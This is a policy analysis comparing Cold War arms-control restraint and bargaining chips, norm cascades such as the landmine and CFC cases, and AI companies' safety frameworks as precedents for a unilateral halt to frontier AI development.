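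The moratorium held for almost three years without inspections, but the two sides could not turn it into a treaty. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. American tests that autumn suggested that the limit was closer to 20 kilotons, so Washington asked for far more inspections than Moscow would accept. According to Burr and Montford, the 20-kiloton figure was wrong because Air Force analysts had overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union has, and the analysts' work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for years.

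After a hostile summit in Vienna in June 1961, Kennedy's officials mainly tried to ensure that Moscow got the blame when the talks failed. On August 30 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later, so it must have been preparing while it was still negotiating. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* pointed to Moscow's growing technical motives for testing, such as the development of missile defences. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union, but McDonnell notes that its hastily prepared tests were of little scientific use.

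The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. That is nearly as many as they and Britain had exploded in the atmosphere from 1953 to 1958, so the moratorium seems to have postponed many tests without preventing them. The moratorium also made American officials suspicious of the next Soviet offer.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

In a speech at American University in June 1963, President Kennedy said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. This pledge is a standard example of GRIT, but the United States gave up very little by making it, because its last atmospheric test had been in November 1962 and it continued testing underground.

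The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called Kennedy's speech the best by any American president since Roosevelt. Until late that spring, Khrushchev had rejected any treaty that left out underground tests, but he now accepted one. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963, eight weeks after the speech.

No other case of restraint produced a treaty so quickly, but circumstances helped Kennedy a great deal. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009) suggests that the fright of the Cuban Missile Crisis may have pushed both governments to finish. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, and the chief American negotiator thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing. Washington had first offered a limited ban in 1959, so the terms were familiar. Each side could also detect the other's atmospheric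 tests from abroad, which removed the argument about inspections.

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't slow the arms race. Scoville (1977) called it an environmental agreement more than an arms control one, because both countries moved their tests underground and tested more often than before. Limits on releasing AI models have the same weakness because they don't restrict training.

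### Nixon and biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited American biological research to defence and ordered plans to dispose of the stocks. Field trials had convinced the army that it could carry out a large biological attack, so the weapons probably worked. But the United States had few of them, and Nixon's science advisers considered them slow, unreliable and hard to store. His National Security Council judged their value for retaliation to be "not great". The country kept its nuclear and chemical weapons.

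Moscow had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. By August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that its position was changing, and in early 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a separate biological ban. The superpowers then released identical drafts, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) think Nixon's decision built momentum for the convention. They add that Britain had already proposed such a treaty, and that both superpowers seem to have treated it as a step towards nuclear agreements they cared about more.

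After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention did not provide for inspections, which might have exposed it sooner.

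The Americans had tried to show that they were sincere by destroying their stocks publicly and inviting the Soviet health minister to a converted weapons facility. A senior Russian academic later said that the Soviet military would not have believed them whatever they did. Nixon's restraint helped to produce a treaty but did not restrain the Soviet Union. The United States could tolerate this because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. It is less clear what would protect a country that had stopped developing AI from a rival that secretly built superintelligence.

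### Gorbachev's test moratorium

On August 6, 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, at first for five months. He extended the moratorium several times and ended it after a U.S. test in February 1987. The United States held more than 20 tests during the 19-month moratorium.

This sacrifice was smaller than it looked, because the Soviet Union was finishing a round of modernisation while the United States was in the middle of one. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had no more tests to do. His officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. They had some reason for this suspicion, since a Soviet paper from 1986 describes how limits on testing could constrain American work on space weapons. The older moratorium also hurt Gorbachev, because some of Reagan's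 officials remembered its sudden end and were determined not to be fooled by another one.

Reagan refused to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing and invited Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada. No test ban followed, but the two governments held six expert meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, visited each other's test sites in 1988, and in 1990 ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limit the size of explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive the subject. Goldstein and Freeman found that it improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, American allies and a few members of the administration.

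Gorbachev could keep up his moratorium on nuclear tests for 19 months because existing Soviet warheads still deterred an attack. In Gan's example, an AI leader that halts development has only 12 months before its rival catches up.

### The reciprocal cuts of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, take its bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. The land-based weapons alone included roughly 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. Bush said he would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but asked it to take similar steps.

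The United States lost little by it. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, the Gulf War had demonstrated what precise conventional weapons could do, and Bush wanted to save money. Some in the Navy already wanted nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships. Bush also worried about who controlled Soviet warheads, because plotters had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August.

Gorbachev replied on October 5 by promising to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles. He also took 503 long-range missiles off alert and announced the retirement of three more submarines, which had 48 launchers in total. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range warheads then range from about 12,000 to 22,000, so nobody can say exactly how many the exchange removed. Some Soviet officials doubted that Bush was sincere, but their country was running out of money,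 and one of them calculated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles.

No treaty has ever limited these short-range weapons, but the exchange helped lead to START II, a treaty on long-range missiles, and to joint work on securing warheads.

Gorbachev's list also included a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Washington had refused the same offer from him in 1985, but this time it prompted members of Congress to propose an American halt. That became law in 1992, and the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since. By 1991 the Americans had almost finished modernising their forces and no longer saw Gorbachev as an enemy. Because both changes happened together, the comparison can't show which mattered more, but the 1985 refusal shows that the offer alone was not enough.

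### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

The best evidence for bargaining chips comes from *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (Cooper, 2025), written by a former Pentagon arms control official. Missile defence is the first of Cooper's three main examples to produce a treaty. In 1967 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both give up defences against long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. The United States then went ahead with its own system, which Nixon renamed Safeguard and redesigned to protect missile and bomber bases. In 1969 funding for Safeguard survived in the Senate by a single vote. A year later, Nixon's officials defended the system as something to trade.

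The Soviet Union entered the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. In 1972 it signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side two sites with up to 100 launchers per site. A later protocol reduced this to one site.

The timing supports Cooper, but Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, doubts that Safeguard caused the change. Soviet leaders could see that it had weak support in Congress, and they may have had their own doubts that missile defence was affordable or would work. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that the Nixon administration's negotiation of the treaty served disarmament, stability and American advantage at once, so Washington had reasons to want the limits anyway.

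Safeguard was also easy to give up. The United States opened the one site it was still allowed and soon closed it because it wasn't worth the cost. Washington kept the technology it valued more, missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The Soviet Union had them about five years later. The Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs would support the SALT agreements only if they got these warheads, a new submarine and a sea-launched cruise missile, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

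### Cruise missiles

Supporters of the long-range cruise missile also defended it as a bargaining chip in the 1970s. But it turned out to be cheap, accurate and useful, and the armed forces came to want it. By 1982 the United States planned to buy more than 8,500, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory*. The article correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would follow. It also found that supporters had called almost every new strategic weapon of the SALT years a bargaining chip, and that only missile defences had led to limits instead of deployment.

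Negotiators eventually restricted some cruise missiles. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have delayed the ground- and sea-launched versions by a few years, but the United States never ratified it. A 1987 treaty eliminated the ground-launched ones. The sea-launched ones were especially hard to limit because a nuclear version looks just like a conventional one from the outside. President George H. W. Bush took the nuclear ones off American ships in 1991 without a treaty.

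The MX, a large missile with ten warheads, had a similar history. Reagan's officials told Congress that it would help win cuts in Soviet missiles, but Woolf finds no evidence that they ever planned to cancel it. The United States agreed to scrap it only in 1993, after the Pentagon had lost interest in it.

### NATO's dual-track decision

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit Western Europe but not the United States. NATO responded in December 1979 with its "dual-track" decision to base almost 600 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, unless negotiations removed the need for them.

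The decision led to huge protests in Western Europe. When the first missiles arrived in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on both medium- and long-range weapons. In January 1985 they agreed to return. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Under inspection, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

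Most of the former American officials whom Cooper interviewed were sure that the missiles had been decisive, and one called them "absolutely essential". They had worked on the policy, so they had reason to think so. Woolf replies that the missiles immediately ended the talks, and that the treaty owed at least as much to Gorbachev's wish to reform his country. Cooper answers that Moscow agreed to return to the talks two months before Gorbachev took power.

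They may both be right about different stages. The missiles, or the failure to stop them, probably help explain why the Soviet Union returned to the talks. But it made its largest concessions in 1986 and 1987, under Gorbachev. The missiles gave him more to gain from a treaty, though another Soviet leader might have kept refusing one.

The dual-track decision was also a form of restraint, since NATO waited four years before deploying any missiles. It resembles a conditional halt to AI development with a fixed end date. But the missiles took years to build and install, so Soviet leaders could see the deployment approaching and had time to reconsider.

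### Missile defence at Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years. In return, Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory. Reagan had written in his diary a year earlier that he would not trade SDI for a Soviet offer to reduce weapons, and at Reykjavik he refused to. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* also opposed such a trade, arguing that the cuts on offer did not justify giving up or delaying what SDI might achieve.

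The immediate result was the loss of the most ambitious disarmament deal that two nuclear powers have ever discussed. In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for the INF Treaty. The two sides also signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991 without new limits on missile defence, but SDI never produced the shield Reagan wanted.

Reagan kept the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and the chance to abolish nuclear weapons did not come back. His admirers can say that he got two treaties anyway, but Gorbachev had other reasons to sign. A bargaining chip is useful in a trade only if its owner values it less than what the rival would give up for it, and Reagan valued SDI more. Trump talks about the American lead in AI much as Reagan talked about SDI.

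### Why the record is hard to read

In nearly all of these cases, leaders, budgets and crises changed at the same time as the weapons, so it is hard to credit either restraint or bargaining chips for the outcome, even for a single weapon. Cooper, for example, says START led the United States to cancel two mobile missile projects, while Bidgood and Revill list the same projects among the things Bush gave up unilaterally two months after signing START.

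People also remember cases selectively. Woolf complains that believers in bargaining chips start with a successful treaty and look back for the spending that preceded it. Supporters of unilateral restraint can do the same with Kennedy's speech. Suppose governments tried restraint 20 times and a treaty followed in five of those cases. If historians wrote about all five successes but only three of the 15 failures, their readers would see a success rate of 63% instead of 25%.

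Some of the forgotten cases are probably discouraging. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) disputes the idea that other countries stop when the United States does. The United States stopped adding long-range land-based missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054, but the Soviet Union kept building until it had about 1,600. This is weaker evidence against restraint than it looks, because the Americans were about to put several warheads on many of their missiles, so Moscow had little reason to think they had stopped. In 2019 Russia declared a moratorium on deploying medium-range missiles. NATO did not match the moratorium, which has since ended.

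A fairer test would start with every act of restraint, including those that nobody reciprocated. Rose's 1988 book partly did this by examining how the Soviet Union responded when the United States held back on testing, producing or deploying weapons. McDonnell chose three cases with different outcomes: one success, one failure and the moratorium that began well and collapsed. Samples this small can suggest which conditions matter, but they can't provide a reliable success rate.

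### What separated the successes from the failures

The table shows a rough judgement of each case on four conditions. For the bargaining chips, "owner" means the United States, and the last condition is whether Moscow was willing to limit its own weapons too.

| Case | Value to the owner | Easy to resume or rebuild? | Could the rival check? | Did the rival want out too? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
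| Test moratorium, 1958 | High | Yes | Partly | For a while | Held for three years, then collapsed |
| Kennedy's halt, 1963 | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty in eight weeks |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Not quickly | Partly | No | Treaty, which Moscow secretly broke |
| Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985 | Medium | Yes | Mostly | No | No match; talks later |
| Short-range weapons, 1991 | Low | Not quickly | Partly | Yes | Match within days; no treaty |
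| Safeguard | Low | Not quickly | Yes | Probably | ABM Treaty |
| Cruise missiles | Grew over time | Yes | Poorly | Partly | Mostly kept |
| Medium-range missiles in Europe | Medium | Not quickly | Yes | From about 1986 | INF Treaty |
| SDI | Very high to Reagan | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Not traded |

Governments usually gave up weapons they could do without, including Nixon's biological weapons, Bush's artillery shells and Safeguard, the critics' best example. Both sides therefore draw on cases that were much easier than AI. A government that halts AI development gives up systems it doesn't have yet, and its officials may expect those systems to be more valuable than anything it already has.

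Future AI could also be worth much less than its supporters expect. Nixon said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and some AI researchers say much the same about superintelligence. If a government believed them, it would give up less by halting AI development, as Nixon did by renouncing biological weapons. But Nixon had a safer weapon to fall back on, while a government that halted AI development would have to rely on its existing AI, its armed forces and its remaining lead.

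The test moratoriums are more useful precedents for how quickly a halted activity can resume. In 1961 the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion two days after announcing that it would resume testing, and the Americans weren't properly prepared. A company that had kept its chips and staff could restart a training run about as quickly. The nuclear powers also raced to test before the 1958 deadline. If a government announces an AI halt months in advance, developers will likewise have a strong incentive to train as much as they can before it starts. Gorbachev gave the Americans little more than a week's notice of his moratorium, though some of them suspected that he had finished his tests first.

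Being able to see violations mattered most after a treaty was signed. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk and later corrected this, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. American satellites could photograph the radar but not the work inside laboratories, and the Soviet biological weapons programme went on for nearly two decades. In this respect, training an AI model is more like laboratory work than building a radar, although the largest data centres are easy to find. The superpowers partly solved a similar problem in the 1980s with inspections, and in 1986 Moscow let American scientists set up seismometers near its main nuclear test site.

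Of the four conditions, the rival's own wish to stop seems to matter most. Khrushchev in 1963 and Gorbachev in 1991 both had their own strong reasons to accept a limit, and a first step gave them an occasion to do so. Reagan had no such reason in 1985, and he still had none after 19 months of Soviet restraint.

Countries that are catching up in an arms race rarely want to stop. Cooper points out that in 1967 the United States was ahead and proposed a freeze on nuclear forces, which the Soviet Union rejected because it was closing the gap. By the early 1980s the two had changed places. The Soviet Union supported a freeze, and Reagan opposed one because it would lock in the Soviet advantage. Bidgood and Revill similarly suggest that unilateral steps are more likely to succeed when weapons development has levelled off. AI development hasn't levelled off, and China is catching up, so its position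 in 2026 looks more like the Soviet Union's in 1967 than in 1991. The main exception is the 1958 proposal, which came from the country that was behind.

The record does not suggest that an active AI programme would be a good bargaining chip either. AI companies earn money from their models and governments want to use them, so an American programme would probably gain defenders over time, as the cruise missile did. Restrictions on selling computer chips to China are more like the missiles in Europe, because they put pressure on the rival and Washington could still trade them away after halting its own programme.

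A successful bargaining chip can still produce a treaty that doesn't last. In START II, Russia agreed to give up the heavy missiles that the United States had wanted to eliminate for 20 years. Woolf thinks Russia accepted because it was weak and short of money. The treaty never took effect, and Russia withdrew from it in 2002, after the United States had left the ABM Treaty. Russia then modernised the forces it had promised to cut. If China signed an AI treaty because it was short of computer chips, it might comply only until it could make enough of its own.

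## Whether early movers change what other states consider acceptable

A treaty may last longer if governments come to see the forbidden activity as wrong, because they then have a reason to comply even after the balance of power changes. Some supporters of a unilateral halt hope that one country could start this change by example. As others copied its halt, a rival that kept trying to build superintelligence would look increasingly like an outlaw.

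Political scientists call a shared standard of proper behaviour a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of a norm into three stages:

1. **Emergence:** Campaigners persuade a first group of governments to adopt the norm, usually with the help of strong domestic movements.
2. **Cascade:** Other governments follow quickly, many of them without domestic pressure. They want to look legitimate, fit in with other states or think well of themselves.
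3. **Internalisation:** The norm becomes so familiar that hardly anyone debates it.

Women's suffrage fits this pattern well. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848, the year of the first American women's rights convention, and 1930. About 48 more did in the next 20 years.

A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink find that it rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm, which today would mean 65 of the UN's 193 members. Which states adopt the norm also matters. A state is "critical" if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state, as with a major producer of a weapon, or if the state has unusual moral standing, as South Africa had under Nelson Mandela.

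Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has explained why norms reach a tipping point or how to predict when they will. Many never do, including temperance, although many of its organisers also worked for women's suffrage. The theory is therefore better at describing past successes than at predicting whether an AI halt would spread.

### Landmines

In October 1992 the United States passed a law suspending exports of antipersonnel landmines, the first such law in any country, according to the Office of Senator Patrick Leahy's *Landmines & Cluster Munitions*. In 1994 it also became the first country to call for the mines' eventual elimination, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. In 1996 President Clinton stopped American forces from using most types, and the United States introduced a UN resolution urging a treaty to ban the mines.

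The United States wanted to negotiate the landmine treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block a decision. Canada instead invited willing governments to separate talks and set a deadline of the end of 1997 for a treaty to be ready to sign. By May 1997, 60 countries supported a ban, about a third of the world's countries. France and Britain, which both made landmines, joined them in mid-1997, and 122 countries signed in December. Finnemore and Sikkink see this as a tipping point, after which support spread rapidly from state to state, but Canada's deadline could also explain much of the rush.

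The United States, Russia and China did not sign the mine ban treaty. Clinton said he could not "in good conscience" accept the treaty as drafted, and Washington argued that the United States needed mines to defend South Korea. The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that opposition from great powers can even help a norm spread. One reason may be that the remaining governments don't have to weaken the terms to keep a great power in the talks. A treaty without the great powers can work for a weapon that dozens of armies use, but a superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries most able to build such a system.

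The norm did seem to influence the United States, which is outside the treaty. The country has not produced antipersonnel mines since 1997 and later made this official policy, according to Just Security. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. But two years later it approved sending some to Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. The norm restrained governments that had little use for landmines, but it was much weaker where war made the mines valuable again.

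### CFCs

Sweden banned CFCs in aerosol sprays in January 1978, two months before the United States did. Some countries followed, but Europe's main CFC-producing countries refused. DuPont and other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American ban, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). For several years, Americans seemed to have given the rest of the world a free ride, as some had warned.

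British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1986 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, announced its support for global limits. Its own scientists had concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe show that the company also had commercial reasons. The American aerosol ban had left factories with spare capacity, which helped keep CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers wouldn't buy them while cheap CFCs were available. It also expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing, and global limits would bind its foreign competitors too.

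DuPont was much less keen on rules for Americans alone. *Du Pont*, a critical history, quotes the company's 1987 testimony to Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". European manufacturers suspected that DuPont supported global limits because it had made a breakthrough in substitutes. They eventually accepted limits, partly because they could profit from substitutes too.

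The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their production and imports of certain CFCs by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). They were only about a seventh of the UN's members at the time, far below the supposed tipping point. But they included most of the big producers, and the protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Every UN member eventually joined the protocol.

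The 1978 American ban on CFC aerosols helped produce the Montreal Protocol, but mostly by changing what American industry wanted. An AI halt could work the same way if the American companies it stopped lobbied for a treaty to stop their foreign competitors. But they might just as easily lobby to end the halt. DuPont had a more profitable product to switch to, while an AI company that stopped building better models would have to depend on income from its existing ones.

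### Anti-satellite missiles

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The test left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. The following April, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth.

Canada joined the US moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests in May 2022, New Zealand in July, and Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea by the end of October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). On December 7, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment (*Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). Voting for the resolution was easier than making the pledge,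 and by January 2025 only 37 countries had followed the United States, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025). Including the United States, that is about 20% of UN members. The total was still around three dozen in October 2026.

Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites in anti-satellite tests. Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained, so the pledge has not persuaded any of the other three. Foye and Rosa Hernández (2022), in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, report that opponents objected that the United States already had the capability. The objection has some merit, because the United States had not run such a test since 2008. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military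 Benefits* that the United States would almost certainly not have stopped if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites.

Russia and China want a treaty banning weapons in orbit, which would block the interceptors planned for Golden Dome, Trump's missile shield. The United States calls bans on technologies unworkable and prefers rules about behaviour. The Lowy Institute article *Golden Dome* concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little that it values. It also points out that the American pledge never became law and was missing from the seven proposals the United States presented to a UN working group in July 2026.

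No country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile from Earth since the pledge, but this is weak evidence that the norm works. There were 16 destructive anti-satellite tests of all kinds in the 54 years before the pledge. If tests came at random at that rate, a gap as long as the one since April 2022 would occur about a quarter of the time.

The rivalry has moved to weapons that the pledge doesn't cover, much as nuclear testing moved underground after 1963. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it has weapons in orbit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). On December 5 an American admiral said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and tried to hide it, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026).

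### Why the most important states often stay out

A country that can't shoot down satellites gives up nothing by promising not to, and it earns some praise. Such countries join early, so the number of adopters is a poor guide to what the remaining states will do. Great powers have more to give up and depend less on other countries' approval. Finnemore and Sikkink expect the most eager adopters to be states that feel insecure about their international standing.

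Widespread adoption can still make refusing less attractive. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a rival gets 5 by racing alone and 4 by matching the leader's halt. Suppose that, under a norm against racing, any country that races loses 1.5 points in prestige, trade and cooperation. Racing alone now yields only 3.5, so the rival does better to match the halt. If both race, each gets 0.5, which is still more than the 0 it would get by holding back alone. The norm has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

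But if winning alone is worth 20, the norm would have to reduce the rival's payoff by more than 16 points to have this effect. The landmine norm never imposed a penalty anywhere near that large on the United States. American officials mostly had to explain themselves, which Finnemore and Sikkink take as a sign that the officials recognised the norm.

### Scientists, firms and publics

Norms also spread through people who don't work for governments. Two chemists in California warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. The following June, SC Johnson announced it had removed CFC propellants from its production lines, almost three years before the American ban. Other consumer companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Finnemore and Sikkink also describe how ecologists persuaded Mediterranean governments to create agencies to clean up the sea, then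 got them to hire like-minded ecologists.

An American halt could help Chinese researchers who already worry about losing control of AI, because their superiors could no longer dismiss the danger as something Americans only talk about. But these researchers have little influence, and the Chinese government restricts the independent movements that usually persuade governments to adopt a norm early. If China joined a norm against superintelligence, it would probably do so late and in response to other governments.

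Pressure from customers may be weaker too. Someone who switched to a different aerosol spray lost almost nothing, while a business that refuses to use the best AI model may fall behind its competitors. AI companies can copy one another's safety policies without any government acting, but they may also fall behind if their policies are too strict.

### What a cascade on AI would look like

Frontier AI resembles anti-satellite missiles in that few countries can build it and their governments expect it to have great military value. But it is more like CFCs in that a country that builds superintelligence could suffer from it along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have much less to gain by staying outside a norm.

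To restrain AI out of self-interest, a state would first have to believe that its own AI could endanger it. Debris from anti-satellite tests also endangers the country that creates it, but Russia's foreign ministry denied that the debris from its 2021 test was a threat. The ozone hole was harder to dismiss because scientists could measure it. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, norms spread most easily when they are clear and protect innocent people from physical harm with an obvious cause. Campaigners against landmines could point to more than 25,000 civilian casualties a year. Campaigners for an AI halt have to warn of a future disaster whose likelihood experts dispute, and define which models are too capable.

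Norms may also spread too slowly to protect a leader that has already stopped. Five years passed between the American landmine moratorium and a treaty, and nine and a half between the American aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol, while the halted leader in Gan's example has only 12 months. An American halt would therefore be more useful if campaigners had already persuaded many governments, because it could then help an existing norm gain wide acceptance instead of having to start one.

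Counting countries would be a poor way to judge whether that had happened, because most have no frontier AI to give up.

| What other countries do after an American halt | Is it a cascade? |
|---|---|
| 150 vote for a UN resolution supporting it | No, because a vote binds nobody |
| 65 without advanced AI developers pass bans | By the usual count, but it barely slows the race |
| Several with advanced developers or vital chip suppliers pass bans within a year | Probably, if they aren't just avoiding American penalties |
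| China stops comparable work and lets others check | Yes, if it isn't simply short of chips |

A test modelled on the Montreal Protocol would weigh countries by their computing power. It would have to exclude the United States, whose share is so large that it could come close to passing the test by halting alone. Countries with two thirds of the remaining computing power would have to join, and they probably could not reach that share without China.

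Chinese officials might change how they defend their AI programme before China changes its laws. American officials have defended their landmines as an exception for Korea, and so have conceded that most countries should not use them. If Chinese officials began to call their most advanced training runs a regrettable necessity, the norm of restraint would have started to affect them.

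## Whether AI companies copied one another's safety commitments

AI companies' safety commitments are a closer precedent for AI restraint than landmines or aerosol sprays, because since 2023 the companies have made them in front of competitors who could follow or ignore them. A company that copies a rival's limit on what it trains or releases can lose customers and fall behind, while copying a document requires little sacrifice. Copied limits are therefore much better evidence that a rival might match a halt.

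### From a scaling policy to the Seoul summit

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under each policy, the company lists capabilities it would consider dangerous, tests its models for them, and describes the protections it needs before going further.

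The resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI and Google copied Anthropic, because all three had heard the idea from others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped develop the idea in 2023 and pitched it to the industry, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by the Anthropic employee who later led the rewrite of the policy. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park that November.

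Governments then helped to spread the promise to stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish frameworks by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company chose for itself. Nobody could penalise a company for moving its thresholds. By the end of 2025, METR had found published frameworks from only 12 companies.

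Chinese companies copied less of this. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed in Seoul, and two other Chinese developers joined later, but none of the three was among METR's 12. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate pledge through a national industry alliance. They promised safety teams, testing and more transparency, but set no thresholds at which they would stop. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published the closest Chinese equivalent to the Western frameworks. It does set thresholds, but Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed research institute, with less to lose from a delay than a company that depends on selling models.

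### How the promise to stop became conditional

The three companies that published frameworks first have all since made some of their protections depend on what their rivals do.

| Company | Early promise | Later condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards aren't ready (September 2023) | Won't commit to following its recommendations for the industry alone (February 2026) |
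| OpenAI | Stop developing a model whose risk is still "critical" after safeguards (December 2023) | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Put a model on hold, or take other measures, if it crosses a threshold before safeguards are ready (May 2024) | May not adopt some protections unless the rest of the field does (February 2025) |

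Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This reasoning applies the critics' argument against halting first to a company.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that help double the pace of AI progress.

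- If Anthropic has such a model and clearly nobody else soon will, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

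These commitments leave out the most likely situation in a close race, a careless competitor with nearly equal capabilities. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. The last commitment is a written promise to copy rivals, but only where copying would not slow the company down.

The employee who led the rewrite argues that people had misread the original policy. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, METR's 2023 proposal had suggested an escape clause in case others rushed ahead, and a voluntary pause was never a core goal. The main aims were to push companies to improve their safeguards and to test rules that governments might adopt later. Anthropic did get better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and the employee credits the policy for this. But protecting future models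 from state-backed thieves within about two years might have required a pause of several years, and the employee did not think Anthropic should pause alone.

One of the employee's reasons applies to countries too. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer that stopped during such a period would probably seem to be "crying wolf". A government that halted AI development on similar evidence would also struggle to convince a sceptical rival that it had stopped out of fear.

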